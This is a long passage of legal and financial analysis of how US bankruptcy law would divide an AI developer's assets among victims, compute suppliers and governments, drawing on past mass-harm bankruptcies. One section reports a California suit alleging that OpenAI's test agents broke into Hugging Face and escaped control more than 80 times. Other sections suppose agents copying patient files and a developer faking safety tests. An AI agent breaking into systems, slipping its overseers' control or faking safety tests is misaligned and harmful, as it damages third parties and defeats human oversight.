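The top three groups take $26 billion, leaving $74 billion for $420 billion of general unsecured claims. Victims receive 17.6 cents on the dollar, or about $53 billion. Without the compute claims, the $74 billion would be split among $320 billion of claims, and victims would receive 23.1 cents on the dollar, or about $69 billion.

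The compute contracts reduce what victims receive by about $16.5 billion in this example. Secured lenders, the usual concern about creditor ranking, reduce it by less. If they had no collateral and had to share with everyone else, victims would receive 21.4 cents on the dollar, about $11 billion more in total than in the table. Suppliers reduce it by more, even though they rank no higher than victims, because their claims are so large.

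If suppliers could resell enough capacity to halve their damages, victims would get 20 cents on the dollar. If the court estimated victims' claims at $150 billion instead of $300 billion, the rate would rise to 27.4 cents, but victims as a group would receive only $41 billion, and the difference would go to suppliers and noteholders. A $5 billion insurance policy that paid only victims would add nearly $5 billion to what they received, whereas another $5 billion in cash would add about $3.6 billion.

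### Could the cap on landlords' claims help?

The Code does limit what one group of suppliers, landlords, can claim. When a bankrupt tenant abandons a lease of real property, section 502(b)(6) caps the landlord's damages at the rent for one year or for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years' rent. The landlord can also claim rent left unpaid before the filing. According to Pillsbury, the cap exists because huge claims for future rent would otherwise reduce what other unsecured creditors recover. Victims of an AI disaster could object to large claims under computing contracts for the same reason.

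The cap can greatly reduce a landlord's claim. Data-center leases commonly run for 15 years with a fixed annual increase in rent, according to Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026). Rent on a new 15-year lease that starts at $2 billion a year and rises by 3% annually would total about $37 billion. Some courts would cap the claim at 15% of all the remaining rent, or $5.6 billion. Others would cap it at the rent due in the first 15% of the remaining time, or $4.6 billion. The Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2026) describes a recent shift toward measuring by time, which leaves more for victims. A bankruptcy court held in 23andMe's case that the cap applies even to a solvent company, according to Jones Day's *Statutory Cap on Lease Rejection Damage Claims in Bankruptcy* (2026).

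Section 502(b)(6) caps a landlord's claim under a data-center contract only if the contract is a lease of real property. A cloud contract would be hard to call one, because it buys a service and the supplier decides which building the work runs in. Chips are equipment, and the section does not mention equipment leases. The strongest candidates are leases of whole buildings or campuses. Cape Fear Advisors lists one such lease for Anthropic, covering roughly 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky for twenty years. On a lease that long, the cap would be three years' rent.

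Even a building lease may fall outside the cap if it is really a loan. According to the legislative notes to section 502, the cap covers only a "true" lease, in which the landlord keeps the risks and benefits of the property's value when the lease ends, and courts should look at the economic substance rather than the label. One sign of a loan is that the tenant takes on substantially all the risks and duties of an owner. Data center leases may show this sign, because Clifford Chance advises developers of the buildings to seek terms of that sort. It recommends that the tenant bear taxes, insurance and maintenance so that the rent is as predictable as bond payments, and it describes deals in which the tenant also guarantees the building's value at the end of the lease. The guarantee seems more likely to take a lease outside the cap, since ordinary commercial tenants often pay taxes and upkeep.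 A landlord facing the cap would have good reason to argue that its lease was a loan.

Many deals also combine a building, its power supply and the computers inside. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* puts the physical and electrical infrastructure at 30% to 50% of a data center's capital cost. A court could apply the cap only to the rent for the building. This would be easier if the parties had put services in a separate agreement, which Clifford Chance also recommends.

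If $40 billion of the hypothetical's $100 billion in compute damages came from true building leases, and the cap cut that to $8 billion, victims would receive 19.1 cents on the dollar instead of 17.6, or about $4 billion more in total. If a court applied the cap to every compute contract and cut the whole $100 billion to $20 billion, they would receive 21.8 cents, but that reading is far from the statute's wording. *The Wasted Sacrifice of Lessors*, a law review article, objects that the cap discriminates against landlords' claims for lost profits even where it plainly applies. A court that shared this view would be reluctant to extend the cap to cloud companies.

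## Can a bankruptcy court cancel the claims of people harmed?

The victims in the last set of examples received roughly 17 to 27 cents on the dollar. Whether they can collect the rest depends mostly on whether the developer survives. If it reorganizes under Chapter 11 and stays in business, the court's approval of its plan usually cancels the unpaid balance, even for victims who voted no. If it closes down, it still owes the balance but has nothing left to pay it with. The main exceptions to cancellation involve governments, people the company should have notified but didn't, and people it has not yet harmed.

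### From lawsuit to claim

MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reported seven lawsuits over chatbot harms, some for wrongful death, against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. If OpenAI filed for bankruptcy, the automatic stay would freeze private lawsuits like these against the company. The stay ordinarily protects only the party that files, so the cases against Altman could continue unless the court extended it to him.

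Each victim then has to file a claim by a deadline. Governments get 180 days from the start of the case, and in Chapter 11 the court sets the date for everyone else. A creditor who misses the deadline in a reorganization usually gets nothing, and the plan still cancels the debt, although a judge can accept a late claim if there is a good excuse. In a liquidation, a late creditor mostly just moves down the order of payment.

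Next, someone has to value each claim. If 10,000 injured people each had a one-week trial, 20 judges would need about ten years to hear them all. Estimating the claims under section 502(c) avoids this delay. A Chicago bankruptcy court, in an opinion on FindLaw, explained that the judge predicts how the proper court would rule rather than deciding who is right. According to CCBJ, a journal for company lawyers, neither the Code nor the court rules specify how much evidence estimation requires or who bears the burden of proof.

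A claim's estimated value can depend more on the court's method than on the evidence. Suppose a victim has a 40% chance of winning $5 million at trial. One method multiplies the two and values the claim at $2 million. Another values any claim that would probably lose at zero. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld an estimate of zero on that reasoning in *Bittner v. Borne Chemical* (1982), a business dispute. Because causation and fault are so uncertain, many AI claims could have odds below 50%, and the second method might value most of them at zero.

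Injury and death claims have some extra protection. Under section 157 of the federal Judicial Code, a district judge tries them instead of a bankruptcy judge, and a bankruptcy judge can't make the final estimate that determines a victim's payment. Another section preserves the right to a jury. Bankruptcy judges can still estimate these claims for other purposes, and Bloomberg Law's *The Toolbox* describes one limited use, voting on the plan.

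The right to a trial doesn't guarantee full payment, because the trial only settles the size of the claim. If a jury awards $10 million but the plan pays 8 cents on the dollar, the victim receives $800,000. The right also doesn't cover property damage, so if an AI agent wrecks a company's servers, the bankruptcy judge can decide the company's claim. Courts disagree about whether the right covers emotional distress or invasion of privacy without physical injury, which would describe a lot of the harm that chatbots do.

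### Victims can lose the vote

Victims usually vote on the plan long before their claims go to trial, so courts in mass-harm cases often count each victim's claim as $1 for voting. A family that lost a child then gets the same vote as someone with a mild injury. This only makes sense if victims vote in a class of their own. For a class to accept the plan, creditors holding two-thirds of the money owed must approve it, and chip suppliers voting the full value of their contracts would easily control that result if they shared a class with victims.

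Even when victims vote as a separate class, the judge can impose a plan over their objection if another class that gives something up accepts it. The judge must first find that the plan does not discriminate unfairly against the victims and that it respects the absolute priority rule. Victims who vote no can therefore usually stop the owners from keeping the company, but they can't insist on being paid in full.

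### What approval of a plan cancels

Section 1141 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code (*Effect of confirmation*) makes an approved plan binding on every creditor. It cancels debts that arose before the approval, even if the creditor didn't file a claim or vote for the plan.

Bankruptcy can cancel some debts for a company that it wouldn't cancel for an individual. A person who deliberately and maliciously injures someone still owes the money after bankruptcy, because section 1141 preserves certain debts of individuals, including this kind. Those exceptions don't generally apply to large companies, so a developer that knowingly released a dangerous model could cancel its debt to the people it hurt, even though an executive personally liable for deliberate harm would still have to pay.

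Congress did this partly because a reorganizing company needs to offer "a fixed list of liabilities" so that creditors and others can make sensible decisions about it, according to a legislative statement printed with the section. The Senate report, discussing tax fraud, adds that creditors who take over a company should not have to pay for misconduct that was not their fault, and the same reasoning applies more generally. If the victims of an AI disaster became the developer's new shareholders, cancelling the old claims would protect the value of their shares. The argument is weaker when the shares go to new investors who bought cheaply.

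A Chapter 11 plan that sells substantially all of a company's property and ends its business does not cancel the claims against it, just as Chapter 7 does not. The victims' remaining option is then to try to hold the buyer of the business liable.

Section 1141(d)(6), which Congress added in 2005, preserves certain debts that a company owes to US governments because it obtained money or property by fraud. It also preserves debts from whistleblower suits under the federal False Claims Act and similar state laws, and some tax debts. If a developer used faked safety tests to sell a system to the Defense Department, the government could pursue the full amount after the reorganization, but a family whose child died because of the system could not.

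A bankruptcy court can revoke its approval of a reorganization plan, and the discharge of debts with it, if someone obtained that approval by fraud. The request to revoke must come within 180 days of the approval (U.S. Code, title 11, section 1144). If a developer hid evidence about its model until seven months after the approval, its victims would be too late to make the request.

### What California could still do to OpenAI

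California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suit makes nearly every kind of demand a government can, so it is a good test of what a bankruptcy filing would stop, though nothing suggests that OpenAI is about to file.

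A government's suit could continue because section 362(b)(4) exempts governments from the automatic stay when they enforce their "police and regulatory power". According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress meant this exemption to be narrow, protecting public health and safety but not a government's own financial interest in the debtor's property.

Court orders about a company's conduct would also survive bankruptcy. A judge could order OpenAI to change how it isolates and monitors its test agents, and California could enforce the order during the bankruptcy even if obeying it was expensive. According to Lexplug's summary of *Penn Terra Ltd. v. Department of Environmental Resources*, an appeals court let Pennsylvania enforce an environmental clean-up order against a bankrupt company that had to spend its assets to comply. Enforcing such orders protects the public but may leave less money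 to divide among people already hurt.

The state's money demands would be different, because California would have to file a claim for them like everyone else. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At one violation per episode, each defendant would owe about $200,000. If a court counted a million misled users as a million violations, each would owe $2.5 billion. California could have the court fix the amount, but under *SEC v. Brennan*, as quoted in an appeals court opinion on FindLaw, the bankruptcy stay prohibits "anything beyond the mere entry of a money judgment". In 2024, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Jersey found that the state's environmental regulator had broken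 the stay by taking further action after it had won a money judgment.

California also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organizations lost. It is less certain that the state could continue with this part, but the Ninth Circuit's *City & County of San Francisco v. PG&E Corp* (2006) is a close precedent. After the utility Pacific Gas & Electric went bankrupt, the state and the city sued its parent company under the same unfair-competition law in the same San Francisco court, alleging that the parent had taken billions of dollars from the utility. Everyone agreed that the injunction and penalties were law enforcement. The majority held that the restitution claim was too, because the governments would not keep the money and the threat of repayment deters wrongdoing. Judge Callahan disagreed, arguing that a demand to return money is mainly about money. According to the San Francisco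 City Attorney's *City, State Allowed to Pursue Restitution of $4.6 Billion for Ratepayers* (2006), about $4.6 billion was at stake, and the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling.

The judges were deciding which court would hear the case, although they applied the same test that governs the stay. The defendant was also the solvent parent. A restitution claim against a bankrupt OpenAI would compete directly with other creditors' claims, so a judge might find Callahan's view more persuasive in that case. Either way, California could not collect until the bankruptcy court distributed the money.

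Abatement, which means ending the nuisance, is the hardest demand to classify. An order to secure a testing system is plainly about conduct. But California courts can also make defendants pay into a fund that cleans up the problem, which looks much like a money judgment. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the Supreme Court let a bankrupt man discharge his duty to clean up a waste site because by then the state only wanted him to pay for the work. California would be safer asking for an order that requires OpenAI to do the work itself.

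### People who don't yet know they are victims

A discharge cancels only debts that existed before the court approved the plan. Someone hurt later by something the company did earlier may or may not have had a claim by then. For an AI developer, this group could be very large, because a model may contain a flaw that nobody exploits for years, and copies of an open-weight model can stay in use long after the developer has shut down.

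Piper Aircraft went bankrupt in 1991 with at least 50,000 of its planes still flying in the United States. Some would crash through Piper's fault, but nobody knew who would be on board. A court-appointed representative for these future victims filed a claim for about $100 million. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected it in 1995. It held that a person has a claim only if events before the bankruptcy plan was approved created some relationship between that person and the product, such as contact or exposure, and if the liability rests on what the company did before it filed for bankruptcy. The future crash victims had no such relationship, so they could not share in Piper's money, but the bankruptcy could not cancel their rights either.

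In *Grossman's* (2010), the Third Circuit dealt with a person who did have contact with the company before its bankruptcy. Mary Van Brunt bought building materials for her kitchen from the Grossman's chain in 1977. The chain went bankrupt in 1997, and in 2007 she learned that she had mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The court abandoned its earlier rule, under which she would have had no claim until she fell ill, and held that her claim arose when she was exposed. The bankruptcy might therefore have cancelled her claim before she knew about it. The court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether cancelling the claim would be fair, given what notice she had received.

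Here is how the two decisions might apply to an AI developer that released a model in 2027, went bankrupt in 2029 and emerged with an approved plan in 2030:

- A hospital installed the model in 2028, and a hidden flaw lets attackers into its records in 2032. It had contact with the product in time, so it probably had a claim, which the plan may have cancelled.
- The developer's agents copied a clinic's patient files in 2028 and nobody told the clinic. It also had a claim, but a discharge would be open to challenge for lack of notice.
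- A terrorist uses a downloaded copy in 2032 to make a pathogen, which kills someone who never used the model. This person probably had no claim in 2030, so the family could sue the reorganized company for the full amount.

Having no claim in the bankruptcy is good for the family if the developer is still in business, but terrible if it has liquidated, because other creditors will have taken everything. The lack of a claim also complicates the reorganization, because the judge must find that the plan is not likely to lead to liquidation or another reorganization (U.S. Code, section 1129). A developer with millions of copies of a dangerous model in circulation might struggle to show that. *Designing Designer Bankruptcy* (Francus) explains that Congress solved this problem for asbestos by letting courts send present and future claims to a trust. The statute covers no other product.

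A company can't get around the notice requirement through the wording of its plan. ABI's *§ 1141(d)(1)*, a digest of cases, reports a March 2025 ruling in the Babcock & Wilcox bankruptcy that the plan's wording could not avoid the due-process test for future claims. But notice can remain effective for decades. In United Refining's case, also in the digest, the court upheld the discharge of a claim that a dead person's estate brought about 28 years later.

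People injured while the bankruptcy case is under way may recover the most. In *Reading Co. v. Brown* (1968), the court-appointed receiver running a bankrupt company negligently caused a fire that spread to neighboring properties. The Supreme Court ranked the neighbors' claims as costs of the case, ahead of ordinary creditors. If a bankrupt developer kept its model online and carelessly injured someone during the case, that person could ask for the same treatment, while someone injured a week before the filing would get only a small fraction of their claim.

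### Selling the business free of old claims

A developer can also skip the plan and sell its whole business under section 363. The buyer takes the business "free and clear", and the old company keeps the debts and the sale price. This protection benefits the buyer, while the old company doesn't need a discharge because it is going to disappear. Because model weights lose value within months, an AI developer would probably prefer this quicker route to a long fight over a plan.

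General Motors sold its main business through bankruptcy in 2009. Motors Liquidation Company GUC Trust's *Form 8-K* (2016), a filing by the trust that pays the old company's creditors, reprints the Second Circuit's account. The old GM filed for bankruptcy on June 1 and asked the same day to sell the business to a new GM, in which the US Treasury would own more than 60%. The bankruptcy judge heard more than 850 objections in three days and approved the sale on July 5, and it closed on July 10. The new GM agreed to pay for accidents after the sale, even in older cars, but most other liabilities stayed with the old company.

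In February 2014, the new GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. People sued for injuries suffered before the sale and for the lost value of their cars, which they estimated at $7 billion to $10 billion. The new GM argued that the sale order barred these claims. The deadline for claims against the old GM had passed in November 2009, and the old company's trust had already distributed about 90% of its shares in the new one.

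The old GM approved the switch in 2002 although prototypes had never passed testing, and one engineer called it "the switch from hell". By May 2009, a month before the filing, staff had traced the airbag failures to a loss of power and thought the switch was one of the two most likely causes. The company mailed notice of the sale to creditors it knew about and advertised it in newspapers for everyone else. In July 2016 the Second Circuit ruled that the owners and accident victims should have been mailed notice, because the company knew or reasonably should have known about the defect. The court held that enforcing the sale order against them would violate due process, so they could sue the new GM.

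The judges were also not confident in the bankruptcy judge's view that a letter would have changed nothing. Others had won concessions by objecting. State attorneys general negotiated during the sale hearing, and the new GM agreed to honor state "lemon laws", which give buyers a remedy for cars that dealers can't fix.

The ruling also held that the sale order could not protect the new GM from claims about its own conduct after the sale. Such an order would likewise not protect the buyer of an AI business if the buyer kept offering a model it knew to be dangerous. The GM order also did not bind people who bought used GM cars after the sale, because they had no connection with the old GM when it filed for bankruptcy. Someone first harmed in 2032 by a model that the old developer released could make the same argument. Even if that argument succeeded, the victim would still need a reason under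 state law to make the buyer pay for harm caused by the seller's product. Most states give one only in limited situations, such as when the buyer is really the same company under a new name. California more readily holds liable a buyer that continues the seller's product line, but its courts would have to accept that an AI model is a product.

General Motors (2017) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a seller must tell creditors the grounds for their possible claims, and whether an honest buyer should lose its protection from those claims if the notice was poor. Certpool's *General Motors LLC v. Celestine Elliott, et al* records that the court declined to hear the case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had argued that requiring such notice would push companies to invite claims regardless of merit, leaving less for other creditors. The concern about other creditors has some basis, because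 a buyer that expects $10 billion of surprise claims will offer less for the business, and the known creditors will bear most of the loss. But if the court enforces the sale order against unknown victims, they lose the money instead, even though the company could have warned them.

An AI developer might be able to identify its victims more easily than GM could. If it keeps logs of what its agents do, its servers may already hold the names of the organizations they broke into, and a court could well decide that it should have checked. It would have no such logs for a model that other people had downloaded.

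It is also unclear how far the GM ruling extends to other buyers. The American Bankruptcy Institute notes that GM essentially stayed in business after the sale, which made it easier to hold the new company responsible. If an AI developer's investors bought it back through a new company, that company would look much like the new GM. A rival that paid full price for the model's weights would have a better case for keeping its protection from the developer's old liabilities.

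## What did victims recover in earlier mass-harm bankruptcies?

No AI developer has gone bankrupt over mass harm, so the best evidence comes from five bankruptcies over asbestos, a contraceptive device, airbags, wildfires and a train crash. Victims in those cases recovered from about five cents on the dollar to the full value a trust had assigned to their claims. BP, which did not file for bankruptcy after its 2010 oil spill, paid more than the five bankrupt companies combined.

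### Johns-Manville and the cost of a bad forecast

Johns-Manville, once the world's largest asbestos producer, filed for Chapter 11 in 1982. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after exposure, and the company faced thousands of lawsuits, with hundreds more arriving every month. It emerged from bankruptcy in 1988 after moving its asbestos liabilities into a compensation trust, which pays present and future victims in place of the company. RAND, a research organization, put the trust's starting assets at $2.5 billion, including a majority of the company's stock.

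The trust was supposed to pay everyone in full, in the order they filed. In *Testimony of Mark Lederer* (2005), Lederer, the trust's finance chief, told a Senate committee that the company had predicted in its 1986 disclosure statement that the trust would receive 83,000 to 100,000 claims over its whole life. More than 100,000 arrived in the first year. In 1990 a court found that the trust could not pay them all, and nearly all payments stopped until 1995, with exceptions for people in urgent medical or financial need.

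When payments resumed, victims received 10% of the value the trust assigned to their claims. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the trust hoped to raise the percentage later. Instead, the trust halved it in 2001, and it was 5.1% in late 2024. The trust's 2002 schedule valued a mesothelioma claim at $350,000, so at 5% the victim would get $17,500.

In 1983 the forecaster Alexander Walker predicted about 45,000 claims by 2009, but warned that the total could pass 600,000 if large numbers of people with only slight changes on their chest X-rays also filed. According to Lederer, claims for conditions other than cancer reached 573,000. Forecasts of cancer claims were usually more accurate, because cancer rates follow exposure fairly regularly. Claims for milder conditions were harder to predict because they depended on how many people law firms screened and how generous the trust's rules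 were. Forecasts of claims for emotional distress or stolen data after an AI disaster would have the same problem.

The trust received about $2.2 billion in 1988, by Lederer's count, and its money grew enough that by September 2005 it had paid out $3.4 billion and still held $1.7 billion. By December 1992 it owned 80% of the company's stock, leaving 20% for the old shareholders and everyone else, according to a talk that JM Retirees (1993) printed for former employees. Berkshire Hathaway bought the business in 2001, and it now has more than $8 billion of annual sales, according to *Johns Manville & Asbestos* by Motley Rice, a plaintiffs' law firm. The firm puts the trust's total payments at over $5 billion to more than a million claimants, or roughly $5,000 each.

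Manville's payment rate is near the bottom of the range for asbestos trusts. In 2010, RAND listed rates of 6.3% at H.K. Porter's trust, 39.5% at Kaiser Aluminum's, and 38% and 40% at two trusts for companies named J.T. Thorpe.

### A.H. Robins and an estimate that held

A.H. Robins sold the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that caused infections, infertility and some deaths. The company filed for Chapter 11 in 1985, and more than 300,000 people submitted claims. Experts for the parties valued the claims at from about $1 billion to $7 billion. In 1987 the judge set their value at $2.475 billion.

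American Home Products, a larger drug company, then bought Robins. It financed most of the trust and gave Robins's shareholders stock worth roughly $700 million. Most claimants took a flat payment of $725 or less, which required little proof. The trust paid every claim it accepted at the value it had set, then shared the surplus among claimants before it closed in 2000.

The judge's estimate therefore determined how much both the victims and the shareholders received. If the estimate had been $3.2 billion and the buyer had paid the same total price, the shareholders would have received nothing.

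### PG&E paid half its settlement in shares

PG&E is a California utility whose equipment started several wildfires, including the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. According to Fire Victim Trust's *About The Trust*, PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with victims that December, and won approval of its bankruptcy plan in June 2020. The victims' trust received $5.4 billion in cash at the start and another $1.35 billion by January 2022. This cash made up half the settlement, and the other half was PG&E stock.

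PG&E settled separately with insurers and with California governments, and the American Bankruptcy Institute notes that both groups got only cash. Fire victims were paid partly in PG&E stock, so their compensation depended on the company that had burned down their homes. Their trust held nearly a quarter of PG&E's shares. During a severe drought, United Policyholders reported that the trust's head, John Trotter, had publicly expressed concern about the share price. Another deadly fire could have lowered that price and cut the compensation for victims of the earlier fires.

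Taking half of the settlement in shares paid off. The Fire Victim Trust (2024) reported holding 477 million shares, which had to sell for about $14 each to provide the promised half. They traded at around $9 when the trust received them. The trust had sold them all by December 2023, and its assets came to just over $14 billion. If the shares had raised only half of what the settlement assumed, the trust would have had about $10 billion.

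Victims still were not paid in full, because the settlement fixed the amount before anyone had assessed their claims individually. The Fire Victim Trust (2026) reports that it awarded $19.57 billion and paid $13.96 billion. It began by paying 30% of each award in March 2021, and its last payment brought the total to 71.25% in October 2026, almost eight years after the Camp Fire.

PG&E's old shareholders kept a diluted stake in the company, which never paid the $5.6 billion shortfall. The absolute priority rule did not prevent this because it protects only classes that vote against the plan, and the victims had voted for it. Cathy Yanni, who now runs the trust, said the idea that victims would get everything "was never true" and added, "In bankruptcy, no one gets 100%." The Dalkon Shield trust did pay claims in full, though it decided what those claims were worth. PG&E is still in business,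 and PG&E (2026) lists its payments for later fires.

### When someone else has to pay

Takata, a Japanese car-parts supplier, made airbag inflators that could explode and spray metal at the driver. They killed more than 30 people worldwide, and carmakers had to recall tens of millions of vehicles. In early 2017 Takata agreed to plead guilty to fraud in the United States and pay $1 billion: $850 million to carmakers, $125 million to injured people and a $25 million fine. It filed for bankruptcy that June, and a rival, Key Safety Systems, bought most of the business the following spring for about $1.6 billion. Shareholders lost nearly everything. The $850 million Takata owed carmakers under the plea deal was more than half of the sale price.

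Montreal, Maine and Atlantic Railway had far less to offer victims. On July 6, 2013, its unattended oil train rolled into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. Rail Fund's *Our history* puts the damage at about C$1.5 billion and the number of claims at about 4,300. The railway had C$25 million of liability insurance and filed for bankruptcy in the United States and Canada within weeks.

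By December 2015 the victims' fund held about C$460 million, according to Bernstein Shur's *Lac-Megantic Settlement Fund Complete and MMA Plans Effective Today* (2015). The railway's insurance could account for only about 5% of that, and most of the rest came from other companies. The National Observer (2015) counted roughly 25 contributors, and Insurance Journal's *Lac Megantic Train Crash Victims’ Fund to Begin Payments without CP Rail* (2015) lists Irving Oil, General Electric, Shell, ConocoPhillips and Marathon Oil among them. The railway's founder, Edward Burkhardt, also paid in, according to American Bankruptcy Institute's *Victims of Quebec Oil-by-Rail Disaster Agree to 200 Million Settlement*. In return, contributors got protection from further lawsuits over the crash.

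Of the companies facing lawsuits, only Canadian Pacific refused to contribute. It denied responsibility, and in 2022 a Quebec court agreed that it was not responsible. In 2020, Canadian Pacific had bought the company that took over the bankrupt railway's lines in 2014.

### BP paid without filing

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, exploded in April 2010, killing eleven workers and spilling oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP's share price fell by more than half in about ten weeks, and investors openly discussed bankruptcy. Within two months of the explosion, BP agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims and suspended its dividend. By 2018 the total cost had passed $65 billion.

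BP could afford this because it had earned more than $16 billion in 2009, owned oil fields it could sell, and negotiated up to 18 years to pay its largest government settlement. People angry at BP still bought its oil, often without knowing it, because crude oil trades on a world market.

| Company and harm | Means | Timing | What victims received | Business and shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
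| Johns-Manville, asbestos | Trust worth $2.2–2.5 billion in 1988 | Filed 1982; trust began 1988; most payments stopped 1990–95 | 100% for the earliest, then 10%, then about 5% | Business survived; trust took 80% of the stock |
| A.H. Robins, Dalkon Shield | Buyer paid about $3 billion | Filed 1985; trust closed 2000 | The trust's full valuation of each claim | Buyer took over; shareholders got about $700 million |
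| Takata, airbags | Business sold for $1.6 billion | Filed 2017; sold 2018 | $125 million restitution fund, plus a bankruptcy trust | Rival bought it; shareholders lost nearly everything |
| PG&E, wildfires | Regulated utility with captive customers | Filed 2019; final payment 2026 | 71.25% of awards | Business survived; shareholders kept a diluted stake |
| Montreal, Maine and Atlantic, train crash | C$25 million of insurance | Filed 2013; fund complete 2015 | About 29% of estimated damage | New owner took over the lines; founder paid into the fund |
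| BP, oil spill (no bankruptcy) | Over $16 billion of annual profit | Claims fund within two months; settlement payments into the 2030s | Most of a $65 billion bill that also covered fines and clean-up | Business survived; shareholders bore the cost |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. For Manville, Robins and PG&E, they are payments as a share of what each trust decided a claim was worth, so a trust can raise its percentage by valuing claims lower. The Lac-Mégantic percentage is payments as a share of an outside estimate of the damage.

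### Does bankruptcy serve victims?

The argument for using bankruptcy is mostly about coordination. As Francus describes it, a bankruptcy court can stop creditors from breaking up a viable business, which leaves more for victims. A trust can then handle claims much as a workers' compensation scheme does, more cheaply and consistently than trials do. But individual victims lose control of their cases.

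In *Assessing the Legitimacy of the "Texas Two-Step" Mass-Tort Bankruptcy*, law professor Brubaker argues that victims often give up too much in bankruptcy. It caps the total a company must pay, gives victims no way to opt out and seek full payment of a jury's award, and can let shareholders keep value that should have gone to victims. He says future claimants do especially badly. He mainly objects to solvent companies, such as Johnson & Johnson, using bankruptcy to manage lawsuits they could afford to pay. He would reserve bankruptcy for companies that pose a credible threat of not paying in full and on time. An AI developer that owed several times its assets would qualify, as Montreal, Maine and Atlantic did.

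Lac-Mégantic is the strongest example in favor of a single forum. Without one, the first plaintiffs to win could have taken the whole C$25 million insurance policy, which was worth less than C$6,000 per claim if shared among everyone. The single forum also gave outside companies a reason to pay, because they could settle with everyone at once. Claimants still competed with each other. The Wall Street Journal's *The Price of Justice* (2015) reported a draft split, from when the fund was smaller, that gave governments C$123 million and bereaved families C$77 million. By December the families' share had risen to C$114 million.

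Companies can also reach a global settlement outside bankruptcy. Aearo, a subsidiary of 3M, filed for bankruptcy in 2022 to deal with 230,000 lawsuits over military earplugs. A judge dismissed the bankruptcy case in June 2023, and by the end of August 3M had agreed to pay about $6 billion. However, the plaintiffs' lawyers knew that 3M had enough money to pay.

Manville is mixed evidence on whether bankruptcy protects later claimants. Its first rules paid claims in the order they were filed, so the earliest claimants received full payment and too little was left for the rest. The revised rules treated claimants more equally but paid only a small fraction of each claim's value. Even so, someone who fell ill in 2024, more than 40 years after the bankruptcy filing, could collect something. They would probably have received nothing if thousands of separate lawsuits had emptied the company in the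 1980s.

Victims can also gain if the business survives and they own part of it. PG&E's recovery added billions of dollars to what its victims received, and the Manville trust controlled a company that Berkshire Hathaway later bought. Robins's victims had no stake in the company, but they didn't need one because the buyer put enough cash into the trust.

Victims can fairly complain that bankruptcy is slow, but litigation against a solvent company can take far longer. RAND found that asbestos bankruptcies took nearly four years on average from filing to an approved plan, though one company that had negotiated its plan in advance took 70 days. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, fishermen waited until 2008 for the Supreme Court to decide how much Exxon owed in punitive damages, and the Court cut the award by about 80%.

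The criticism that victims received low offers and had little say holds up better. Most women with Dalkon Shield claims accepted $725 or less. RAND notes that future claimants have no vote on an asbestos plan, even though protecting them is supposed to be the trust's purpose. PG&E's victims could vote, but they voted before they knew what their claims were worth and under pressure from a state deadline for PG&E to leave bankruptcy and join California's new wildfire fund. Rejecting the plan might have got them more money, or it might have delayed payment to people who had lost their homes.

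Courts in these cases divided a limited sum better than they judged how large it should be. In both Robins and PG&E, the court approved a fixed total for victims while shareholders kept something. The total was enough for Robins's victims but several billion dollars too low for PG&E's. A fairer plan would have given victims more of the shareholders' stake if their awards exceeded the approved total.

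### Which company does an AI developer resemble?

Takata is probably the closest match for a specialist such as OpenAI. It depended on a narrow range of products and on customers' trust in them, and those customers became large creditors when the products failed. Companies that built their services on a harmful AI model could likewise sue for their losses and compete with injured people for the developer's remaining assets. Takata's inflators also stayed in cars long after the company was gone, as copies of an open-weight model would stay on other people's computers.

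The comparison with Takata is weaker on causation. An exploded inflator leaves fragments and a part number, so investigators can trace an injury to Takata. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, lawyers might argue for years about how much the model contributed and how much the attacker could have done without it. Manville is a closer comparison, since many workers had handled asbestos from several companies. Such disputes could let a developer settle cheaply with victims who can't afford to wait.

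An AI catastrophe could also differ from these cases in speed and scale. Takata's inflators killed people one at a time over more than a decade, which gave the company time to look for a buyer. An AI system that shut down hospitals or a power grid could do most of its harm in a few days. The Lac-Mégantic derailment did its harm even faster, but it produced only about 4,300 claims. An AI developer could face as many claimants at once as Manville's trust has had in its history, with no established way of valuing their losses.

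Takata's customers also had strong reasons to keep it in business. Carmakers needed replacement inflators for the recall, and testing a new supplier's parts takes a long time. PG&E's customers depended on it even more, because few Californians can choose who owns the power lines to their house. A business that uses an AI model, by contrast, can often switch to a competitor's within days. PG&E's 71 cents on the dollar therefore looks more like an upper limit than a forecast for an AI specialist that owes several times its assets. Lac-Mégantic's 29 cents may be a closer estimate, and even that depended on money from other companies.

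Small open-weight developers look more like the railway, because they could cause harm hundreds of times larger than everything they own. Their victims would have to hope that cloud companies, or businesses that had deployed the model, would pay to settle claims against themselves. Anthropic, with perhaps $200 billion in cash, looks more like BP if the bill is around $20 billion. The comparison fails for a much larger bill, because BP could pay out of future profits and Anthropic currently makes barely any profit.

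None of these companies depended on its staff as heavily as an AI developer does. Manville had factories, PG&E had a grid, and Takata's buyer got plants that could keep making seat belts. A bankrupt AI developer would have to persuade its researchers to stay, probably with cash, since its shares would be nearly worthless. The Bankruptcy Code restricts retention bonuses for executives and other insiders, but ordinary researchers can receive them with the court's approval. Those bonuses would be paid as costs of the case, ahead of the victims' claims. If victims received shares in the reorganized company, as PG&E's did, they might have to agree to the bonuses to protect their own compensation.

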